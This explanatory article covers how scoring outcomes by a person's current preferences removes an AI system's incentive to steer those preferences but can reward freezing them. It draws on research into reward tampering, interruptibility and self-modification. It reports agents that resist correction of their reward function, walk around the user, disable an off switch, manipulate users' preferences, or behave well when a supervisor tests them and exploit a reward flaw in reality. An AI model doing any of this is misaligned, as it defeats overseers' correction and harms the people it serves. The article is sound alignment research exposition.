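# Scoring the future by a person's current preferences, and why this can freeze those preferences

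## The question of whose preferences, at what time, should score an outcome

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, a current-preference objective scores every future outcome by the preferences a person has when the system decides what to do. A system rewarded instead for satisfying people's later preferences can get more reward by changing those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Scoring outcomes by current preferences removes this incentive, because the changed preferences don't count. But it can also give the system a reason to keep people from learning, growing or changing their minds.

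*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduces the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food. The instruction "do what Alice wants" can't guide the assistant unless it specifies whether her earlier or current preferences count. If the assistant refuses the order, it overrides what Alice wants now, but if it complies, it ignores a request she made for exactly this situation.

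In a second version of the story, the assistant helps cause the change. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what happened, though at the beginning she might have been horrified by it and called it manipulation. This is steering, in which a system changes a person's preferences because the change raises its score.

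Reversals like Alice's are common. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological evidence that preferences change. People plan to wait for a larger reward, then change the plan as a smaller one gets close. Hunger changes how they weigh risk, and they often value an option more after choosing it. The paper also describes preferences as layered, with momentary wants alongside goals, commitments and values. On that view, Alice may have wanted both things all along, with a different layer prevailing each day, so a reversal need not be a change of mind. Kanwal and Tran criticise most alignment work for still treating preferences as fixed targets. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar criticism of personalised assistants, which aim at the preferences they currently infer and so fail to account for later changes in the user or in society.

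### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe a task for an AI system as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, $H$, is the number of steps whose rewards count toward the total. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

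The reward function stands in for what the person wants, and someone has to infer it from evidence such as clicks, ratings or comparisons between two answers. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a person's reward function, informally, as whatever the best available learning technique would return if someone used it now to find out how the person would rate any possible step. A reward function defined this way reflects more than preferences, because tiredness, false beliefs and mistakes also affect what people click and say. For example, a learning technique that assumes competence may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one true, unchanging reward function that a better technique could recover by removing these influences. They doubt more strongly that anyone could reach it, since earlier work has shown that learning people's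 biases from their behaviour is impossible in general.

Their dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) adds one variable to the standard picture. Besides the state of the outside world at time $t$, written $s_t$, it tracks the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers everything internal to the person that affects their ratings. Each possible $\theta$ has its own reward function,

$$R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

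which rates the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ by action $a_t$. A transition rule,

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

gives the probabilities of the next outside state and the next cognitive state together. The system's action appears on the right-hand side, so what the assistant does today can affect what Alice wants tomorrow.

In the model, $R_\theta$ can also score moments when the person is not in state $\theta$. At the outset, for example, Alice has a view about what should happen on the evening when she no longer cares about her health, and she expressed it in her first request. If one policy were best under every cognitive state Alice could reach, nobody would need to choose which state's preferences to use. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. The ambiguity remains even under their generous assumption that the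 designer already knows all the reward functions and how they change.

The standard model can handle Alice if $\theta$ is made part of the state, so that a single reward function takes her frame of mind into account along with everything else. But the designer must still decide whose rating of each step the function uses. The most natural choice is to rate each step by the $\theta$ at that step, which is already a substantive answer with consequences of its own. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a designer has picked any rule for scoring whole histories, a standard model with the history written into its state can reproduce it, so adopting the standard model does not determine which rule to use.

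### Four ways to keep score

Four candidate answers differ mainly in which cognitive state is used to rate the outcome. Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the number that $R_\theta$ assigns to the step at time $t$, and let $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ be the expected value when the system follows policy $\pi$.

The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)\Big].$$

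One rule is to score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, on the view that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to this rule, because a click records the user's taste at the time of clicking.

The final objective lets the last cognitive state score everything, early steps included:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)\Big].$$

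Scoring an outcome by the preferences a person holds afterwards is appealing because it uses hindsight, and people often refine their judgements as they go. The usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this, if we assume that people judge an answer by their preferences as they are after reading it.

The fixed snapshot reads the person's preferences once, at the start, and keeps them as the standard throughout:

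$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)\Big].$$

Carroll and colleagues call scoring the future by a person's current preferences "initial reward". On one interpretation, a developer uses this rule when they first learn a user's reward function and then train a system against it over long simulated conversations.

The re-read snapshot takes a new reading before every decision. At time $t$ the system looks for the plan that maximises

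$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H-1} r_\tau(\theta_t)\Big],$$

carries out the first action of that plan, reads the person again and starts over. The cognitive state stays at $\theta_t$ while $\tau$ runs ahead, which means that the present reading scores the whole of the planned future. $H$ now measures how far ahead the system plans, and the interaction itself may go on much longer. This rule closely matches one design from the theory of reward tampering, where some agents protect their own present reward function and others ignore the prospect that it will change.

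The fixed snapshot and the re-read snapshot are both current-preference objectives. They agree at the first decision but can differ as soon as $\theta$ changes. The matches with existing systems are loose because they depend on several idealised assumptions, including that the state the system observes is rich enough to reveal the user's frame of mind. Carroll and colleagues, who draw these matches, compare eight scoring rules and find fault with all of them.

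Some invented numbers make the differences concrete. Suppose that Alice begins in a careful frame of mind, in which a week of healthy meals is worth 2 to her and a week of fast food −3. In a relaxed frame of mind she would rate the healthy week 0 and the fast-food week 4. The assistant can encourage her, which means healthy meals and leaves her careful, or it can soothe her, which means fast food and makes her relaxed from the following week on. Over four weeks the totals are these:

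| Scoring rule | Encourage every week | Soothe every week |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 8 | 9 |
| Final | 8 | 16 |
| Fixed snapshot | 8 | −12 |
| Re-read snapshot, as read in week one | 8 | −12 |

Under the real-time rule, soothing scores −3 in the first week, while Alice still minds, and 4 in each week after that. The result depends on the horizon, since encouragement would win by 6 to 5 over three weeks. Under the final rule, even the first week is no longer a loss, because relaxed Alice looks back on it and approves. Under both snapshots, every week of fast food counts as a loss, whatever Alice comes to think of it.

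Suppose the assistant encourages Alice in week one and a friend then talks her into relaxing, with three weeks remaining. Under the fixed snapshot, healthy meals still score 6 and fast food −9, so the assistant refuses to order fast food. Under the re-read snapshot, healthy meals now score 0 and fast food 12, so the assistant places the order.

The table's real-time total of 9 adds points from careful Alice to points from relaxed Alice, which assumes that both use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons between a person's selves at different times. The final rule also needs this assumption, because it compares an 8 from careful Alice with a 16 from relaxed Alice. A snapshot avoids it within any one decision, because Alice rates all the options in the same frame of mind.

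### What a system has reason to influence

Whether an assistant has a reason to change Alice's preferences depends on how they affect its score. A causal influence diagram shows these dependencies. Squares stand for the assistant's decisions, diamonds for its score and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows information the assistant has when it makes that decision.

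The diagrams are used to find instrumental goals, the things an agent has reason to bring about because they lead to more reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for such a goal. The agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase the agent's reward. In a diagram, this means that influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path runs from the agent's action, through X, to the agent's score.

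The path requirement separates means from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The car's destruction is a side effect because, although an arrow runs from the fire to the car, none runs from the car to anything he cares about. By contrast, a robot built to fetch coffee has reason to get beans and to resist being switched off before the coffee arrives, because both lie on the path to its goal.

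*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the criterion to a recommender system whose score is the number of clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so a path runs from the posts through the opinions to the score. Influencing the opinions may raise the score. For instance, posts that stir strong emotions could make the user's clicks easier to predict. The proposed redesign scores the system by the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the score. The redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, unaffected by the posts the user has read since.

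A missing path in the diagram rules out an instrumental goal, but a path that is present shows only that one is possible, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. A user's clicks, for example, might not vary with opinion at all. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that this criterion is still the best available from the diagram alone, because for every path one can construct a situation with the same diagram in which the incentive is real. Their proof covers only a single decision, though choosing a whole policy at the outset counts as one. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they are only as good as the designer's knowledge of what affects what.

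A person can change even when the path is missing, as the neighbour's car shows. A system rewarded only for acting at random would have no instrumental goal concerning Alice, but it could still change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader test. They compare how a person's reward function evolves under the system's policy with how it would evolve under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. They count any difference as influence, including side effects.

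Under the real-time objective, the diagram for Alice's assistant has a path from its actions through her later preferences to its score. Under the fixed snapshot, only $\theta_0$ determines how outcomes are scored, and no action can change $\theta_0$. This reduces the gain from steering her preferences, but the same objective can reward preference freezing, which means keeping her preferences as they are because a change would lower the score. This can happen because her later preferences still affect what she eats, even though they no longer affect how the assistant rates a meal.

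## Agents that judge the future by their present reward function

Researchers first proposed scoring the future by a present standard to stop AI agents from altering their own rewards. An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from an implemented reward function, a rule that turns states of the world into numbers. This function is usually a computer program running on a machine near the agent. If the agent can rewrite that program, doing so may bring more reward than doing the task.

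Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward-function tampering and give examples. A bug in some versions of *Super Mario* lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. Tampering can also be indirect. Developers often train reward functions on human feedback, so an agent could influence the feedback or avoid the person who gives it.

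Some influence on the reward function is harmless. For example, an agent that seeks a correction from its user changes its reward function in a way the user welcomes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore define tampering as influencing the reward function by breaking a condition the user relies on, such as that nobody alters the source code or that the agent doesn't avoid corrections.

### Rocks and diamonds

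Their running example is a gridworld, a board of tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. The board has rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each time step $t$ the agent receives the reward

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

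The implemented reward function has two parameters, $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$, each either +1 or −1. Each parameter has its own tile on the board and switches to its other value when the agent stands on that tile. Another tile represents the user, who sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, whenever the agent visits. At the start both parameters are wrong, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. The designers rely on the agent not to bypass the user or step on the parameter tiles.

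A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive. It sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the board has three rocks and two diamonds, the goal area has room for all five, and the episode is so long that a few extra steps hardly matter. Once the agent has finished moving things, each time step is worth this much:

| Parameters | What the agent collects | Reward received | Value to the designers | Value by the starting function |
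|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 3 rocks | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Corrected by the user | 2 diamonds | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Both set to +1 | 3 rocks, 2 diamonds | 5 | −1 | 1 |

The standard agent compares the rewards it would receive and chooses the 5.

The causal influence diagram for this board has two paths from the agent's action to the reward, one through the positions of the objects and one through the parameters. The designers care only about the positions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' Claim 1 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, because of the path through the parameters. They write "may" because an agent would gain nothing by tampering if its reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state.

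Whether the agent has tampered also depends on which part of the world the designers regard as the reward function. The designers could model the same board as a plain Markov decision process, with the parameter tiles as ordinary features of the floor. An agent that steps on them would then be playing the game well rather than tampering.

### A change of one subscript

The remedy changes what the agent maximises. Let $k$ be the present time step, $m$ the last one, $S_t$ the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that time. At time $k$, a standard agent chooses its action to maximise the expected value of

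$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The agent simulates possible futures and scores them all by its current reward function. If $\Theta_k$ counts a diamond as −1, then a diamond delivered next week counts as −1, even if the agent's reward function will favour diamonds by then. A $\Theta_k$ that assigned higher rewards would raise the agent's scores, but $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent chooses its action. If we replace $\Theta_k$ with a person's present preferences, the formula becomes the re-read snapshot.

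Everitt, Hutter and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the tampering problem. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that governs rewriting. The starting code contains an ordinary problem-solving routine, a set of axioms and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the code itself, the environment as far as the designer knows it, and a utility function, such as the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is, and the machine rewrites itself only once it has the proof. The utility of leaving the code as it is takes into account the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't simply take the first small improvement.

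A rewrite that replaced the utility function with one that was easier to satisfy would also have to pass this test, which uses the utility function in the present axioms. The method's drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some real improvements could have no proof.

Several papers applied the idea to idealised agents. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that maximise, instead of a reward signal, a utility function over their whole history of actions and observations, and that can learn this function as they go. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring considered agents whose actions can replace their own program. Orseau and Ring scored the future by the agent's current utility function, while taking into account that the new program would choose the later actions.

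Judging the future by a fixed reward function doesn't stop an agent from corrupting the evidence it uses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave four kinds of agent a "delusion box" that let them control their own inputs. The box undermined the agents that seek reward, goals or accurate predictions, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected.

### What the 2016 theorem establishes

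Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the idea in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. In a second version, the second part selects the agent's next utility function instead. The model deliberately overstates what a real agent could do by letting the agent make any modification at any time.

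The paper compares three kinds of agent, using the example of a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards between 0 and 1 for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The command is optimal for this agent. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, with $0<\gamma<1$, the command gives the agent a total of $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which no plan can beat. Afterwards the agent can play any moves without lowering this total.

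An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. The command changes nothing in this calculation, so the agent is indifferent to it and might issue it by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts how the command would change its later choices. It doesn't issue the command because it expects that it would then stop trying to win, and so would win less often by its current standard.

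The main theorem concerns realistic agents. Let $h$ be the history of actions and observations before time $t$. Let $Q_1(h,a)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ after $h$, when the first utility function $u_1$ scores the future and the policies that the agent will really have choose its later actions. Suppose that the starting policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by this measure. Suppose also that neither $u_1$ nor the agent's beliefs about its environment depend on which modifications the agent has made to itself. Then at every time $t$, whatever the agent has observed so far,

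$$Q_1(h,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h,\pi_1(h)),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that the agent has by then. In other words, the action chosen by the modified policy is worth exactly as much by the original standard as the action that the original policy would have chosen.

The proof proceeds one time step at a time. Suppose that at time $t$ the agent takes the best action by the original standard, and that this action installs a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation a positive probability, so acting badly after that one lowers the action's expected value. Installing $\pi_1$ would then have been strictly better, which contradicts the assumption that the agent's action was best.

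The theorem allows harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that makes the same choices, or to a policy that would act badly only in situations the agent never reaches. In 2012 Bill Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications, but his result did not rule out harmful modifications by other optimal policies. The 2016 theorem does, because it covers every optimal policy.

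The theorem doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this changes the input to the utility function, not the function itself. The theorem also doesn't help if $u_1$ was wrong to begin with. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that the agent will resist designers who try to correct $u_1$. The agent may also modify itself to stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility.

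### Why the agent may undo its own work

A current-reward-function agent rereads its reward function at every step. At time 1 it maximises reward according to $\Theta_1$, and at time 2 according to $\Theta_2$. If the two differ, it may abandon a half-finished plan, which is called time-inconsistent behaviour. In the gridworld, it could push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive the user's correction, and then spend several more steps clearing the rocks away to make room for diamonds.

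The new formula scores the state $S_t$ by $\Theta_k$, but $S_t$ depends on what the agent does before time $t$. The designer still has to choose whether the agent predicts those actions from the reward functions that will be in force, or as if $\Theta_k$ will stay in force. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call agents that plan for the change in reward function TI-considering and agents that plan as if it won't happen TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. A TI-considering agent is the 2016 paper's realistic agent under a new name, and a TI-ignoring agent corresponds to its ignorant agent.

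### Planning for the change

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In a 2008 talk about the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said this is because the best way to maximise a utility function is to keep maximising that function and no other. In one example, a malicious arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, so the agent's later actions work against its original goal rather than just neglecting it.

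The argument assumes that the agent takes its own later behaviour into account, as a TI-considering agent does. In the causal influence diagram for such an agent, the relevant path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The agent's action at time 1 affects its reward function at time 2, $\Theta_2$. That function determines its action at time 2, which affects the state at time 3. The agent scores that state with its time-1 reward function, $\Theta_1$, so $\Theta_2$ matters only through its effect on the agent's action. For a standard agent, $\Theta_2$ also affects the reward directly, so the agent can get more reward by changing the function to give higher scores.

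To plan this way, the agent works backwards from its last decision. For every state and every reward function it might have at that point, it calculates which action it would take. It then moves back one step, treats those later choices as given, and scores their results by the reward function it would have at that earlier step. The agent therefore needs a model of how its reward function will change as well as a model of the world.

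In the gridworld, the agent starts with a reward function, $\Theta_1$, that favours rocks. In the invented example, it uses this function to compare its options, with the scores shown in the table's last column. If it visits the user, it will collect two diamonds and score −2. If it sets both parameters to +1, it will collect everything and score 1. If it walks around the user and stays off the parameter tiles, it will collect only rocks and score 3, so it chooses this option.

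This is worse for the designers than what the standard agent did, because the standard agent at least delivered the diamonds along with the rocks. It also counts as tampering, because the designers relied on the agent not to walk around the user. The new formula removes the agent's reason to make its reward function more generous, but gives it a reason to keep a mistaken function from being corrected.

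Everitt, Hutter and colleagues claim (Claim 2) that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function counts as preserved if any policy that is best by the later function is also best by the present one, even if some of the rewards it assigns change.

### Planning as if nothing will change

A TI-ignoring agent uses its present reward function to score policies for all the remaining steps, assuming that it will follow the chosen policy to the end. It takes the first action, then plans again at the next step with whatever reward function it has by then. The agent doesn't need to calculate backward from the last step or model how its reward function changes. But whenever the function does change, the agent has planned for a hypothetical future, because it will choose its later actions using a different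 function.

The idea comes from research on agents that people can interrupt. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considered agents that learn their values while acting, and so may have reason to influence which values they learn. He worked out when this is a problem and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, considered an agent that an operator can stop with a red button. If the agent expects reward from carrying on, it may learn to disable the button. They had the agent learn as if interruptions wouldn't affect its future behaviour, so that it would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

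When this method is applied to a changing reward function, the agent assumes that it will choose $A_2$ by $\Theta_1$, whatever $\Theta_2$ turns out to be, so the diagram of what it maximises has no path from $\Theta_2$ to any reward. It follows, again under certain assumptions, that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function in either direction (Claim 3).

In the gridworld, this agent also sets out to collect rocks. It expects the same score whether or not it meets the user, because it plans as if it will want rocks either way. The user's tile lies in its path, and walking around it would waste steps. So the agent crosses the tile, the user corrects the parameters, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on. It never visits the parameter tiles, since that would be a detour with no expected benefit.

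The good result depends partly on the layout of the board. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go on collecting rocks. If a parameter tile lay on its shortest route, it would step on it and switch the parameter. This indifference allows the user to correct the agent in the gridworld, but in 2016 Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated it as a defect, because an agent that ignores the effects of modifying itself might damage its own program.

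### Three assumptions about the reward function

Claims 2 and 3 both need the reward function to be private, meaning it can affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Privacy fails if others can inspect the function and respond to it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro describes an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and shows this to potential attackers to deter them. Omohundro also mentions agents that delete parts of a large utility function to save storage. Privacy fails here too, because the space the function takes up affects what else the agent can do. When the reward function is a person's preferences, privacy fails from the start, because the person acts on them.

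Both claims also need the reward function to be state-based, meaning that the score for time $t$ depends only on the state of the world at that time, not on which reward function is then in force. Omohundro gives an odd counterexample, a utility function that counts how long the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. The best way for the agent to maximise this count is to replace its stored utility function with zero.

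Adding a penalty for changing the reward function would also break this assumption. Even a TI-ignoring agent would then have a reason to avoid the user, because the change itself would lower its score. Everitt, Filan and colleagues considered a penalty on self-modification and concluded that realistic agents don't need one. It would also be hard to write a penalty that allowed only useful modifications, such as faster code.

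Only Claim 2 requires the reward function to be uninformative, which means that knowing the reward functions so far doesn't help to predict the next state of the world. Suppose a user updates a delivery robot's reward function after hearing the traffic news. The robot can learn something about the roads from the update, so a TI-considering robot may have reason to cause one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent changes its reward function because the user's reaction might reveal something useful. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, since it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

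They accept that many real settings will satisfy these assumptions only partly, and they recommend judging case by case how much the failures matter.

### Which learning algorithms produce which agent

Designers usually train an agent with a learning algorithm instead of writing its planning rule by hand, so it matters which kind of agent each algorithm tends to produce. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a common algorithm, meets their definition of safe interruptibility, and that Sarsa, another common algorithm, meets it after a simple change.

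Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the total reward $Q(s,a)$ that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. For that value, Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if something will prevent the agent from taking it. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next.

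In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by a supervisor, a constraint or a fault. In this setting, Sarsa can take two forms. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that actually happened, so its estimates include the effects of later interventions. Virtual Sarsa samples the next action from the agent's own policy, as if nothing would intervene.

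Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both provably settle on the policy that would be best without interventions, provided they try every action in every state often enough. Empirical Sarsa doesn't always have a policy to settle on. When it does, that policy takes later interventions into account but ignores any intervention on the present action. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that get the most reward, account for interventions of every kind.

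The results also correct an earlier explanation of why Sarsa adapts to interventions and Q-learning doesn't. The researchers who found this difference had suggested that it arises because Sarsa is on-policy (it learns the value of the policy it is following) while Q-learning is off-policy. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it ends up behaving like Q-learning.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random, so the goal becomes harder to reach. After 100 million training steps, the agents behaved as follows:

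| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. An agent that ignores interventions leaves the switch alone but also ignores the effects of the whisky, while an agent that accounts for interventions avoids the whisky but disables the switch. The Virtual Sarsa results were somewhat unstable, and individual runs in the off-switch gridworld alternated between strategies.

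In another experiment, the agent had a flawed reward function and could choose to do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent got −3.

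Each algorithm produced the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in the reward function everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa stayed in the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices here, even though they earned the least, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

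These experiments changed the agents' actions but not their reward functions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that when the reward function changes, some variants of Sarsa may naturally be TI-considering and Q-learning may be TI-ignoring, but they leave experimental tests to future work. Their suggestion is plausible because changing an agent's reward function also makes its later actions differ from those it would choose now. The convergence proofs apply only to algorithms that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, which is impractical for large problems.

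Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. TI-ignoring agents are simpler to build, although training them for a hypothetical future may further constrain the training procedure. They also don't prepare for corrections, even likely ones, so an agent about to learn that its user wants diamonds may still push rocks into places where they are hard to remove. Agents that treat the right reward function as fixed but unknown, or that use the function they would have had under a harmless policy, can prepare for several possibilities.

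Langlois and Everitt describe a way to make an agent behave well in both gridworlds. A Q-learning agent drinks the whisky because it learns from the random moves it makes afterwards as if it had chosen them. If it recorded the moves it intended instead, it would learn that moves often go wrong after drinking, and it would avoid the bottle. The designer could make this change for the whisky but not for the off switch. This method works only when an intervention depends on what the policy would do in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who tests the whole policy in simulation. The designer also has to know in advance which changes are accidents and which are corrections.

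## Why the gain from steering disappears, and what influence remains

A recommender system can't rewrite a user's preferences directly, as an agent might rewrite a reward program, but the posts it selects can change what the user likes. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that a designer can do little about this influence but can stop the changed preferences from affecting the system's score. In the terms of *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), this removes the system's motive to influence the user but not its ability to do so.

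In the dynamic-reward model, the real-time objective creates a motive to steer the person's preferences because it scores step $t$ by $R_{\theta_t}$, the reward function the person has at that step. An early action can raise this score by improving what happens in the outside world, or by changing $\theta_t$ so that the person rates the same events more highly.

The fixed snapshot uses $R_{\theta_0}$ instead, which no action can change. Suppose two plans lead to the same actions and outside events, but one leaves the person much easier to please. The fixed snapshot gives both plans the same score, so the system gains nothing by making the person easier to please, however capable it is.

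This argument assumes that the designer has $\theta_0$, but in practice the designer has a trained model of the user. Developers usually fit this model to past click data, which reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that if people had reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks, so the score still depends on how recommendations change people. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. *Discovering Agents* accepts that they probably didn't have the usual procedure in mind, so its objection applies to careless versions of the redesign.

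### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer from the next step on, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state if he has left it. Bob's ratings of these actions depend on his state of mind:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
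|---|---|---|
| Unconverted Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row also covers times when Bob is in the other state. Unconverted Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and converted Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them.

Suppose Bob starts out unconverted and the system plans three steps ahead. The two scoring rules give these results:

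| Scoring rule and policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, always influence | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Real-time, do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Fixed snapshot, always influence | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Fixed snapshot, do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone under the real-time objective, but lower under the fixed snapshot. The first step is a loss of 100 under both rules, because Bob still objects then. Their scores differ for the second and third steps, when Bob has come to enjoy what he sees.

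Under the real-time objective, converting Bob scores higher than inaction only if the horizon is at least three steps. Influence scores 110 points less than inaction in the first step and 90 more in each later step. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction totals 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. These numbers contradict an appendix to the paper, which lists Bob's conversion as worthwhile at every horizon. That would be true under the final objective, where even a single step of influence scores 100 and inaction scores 10.

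Under the fixed snapshot, converted Bob's ratings have no effect on the score. If conversion made Bob rate each step of conspiracy theories at 1,000,000, the real-time total for influence would rise to 1,999,900, while the fixed-snapshot total would stay at −300. This protects Bob only if he is unconverted when the system takes the snapshot, because the same rule favours keeping him converted if he starts out that way.

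A defender of the real-time objective could say that −100 understates unconverted Bob's objection. If he minds becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should object more strongly the longer the change would last, and then converting him would never raise the score. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response. Unconverted Bob would then have to object even more strongly, and neither would have a reason to stop. They compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport how much they care to get the result they want.

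### The same numbers with a different story

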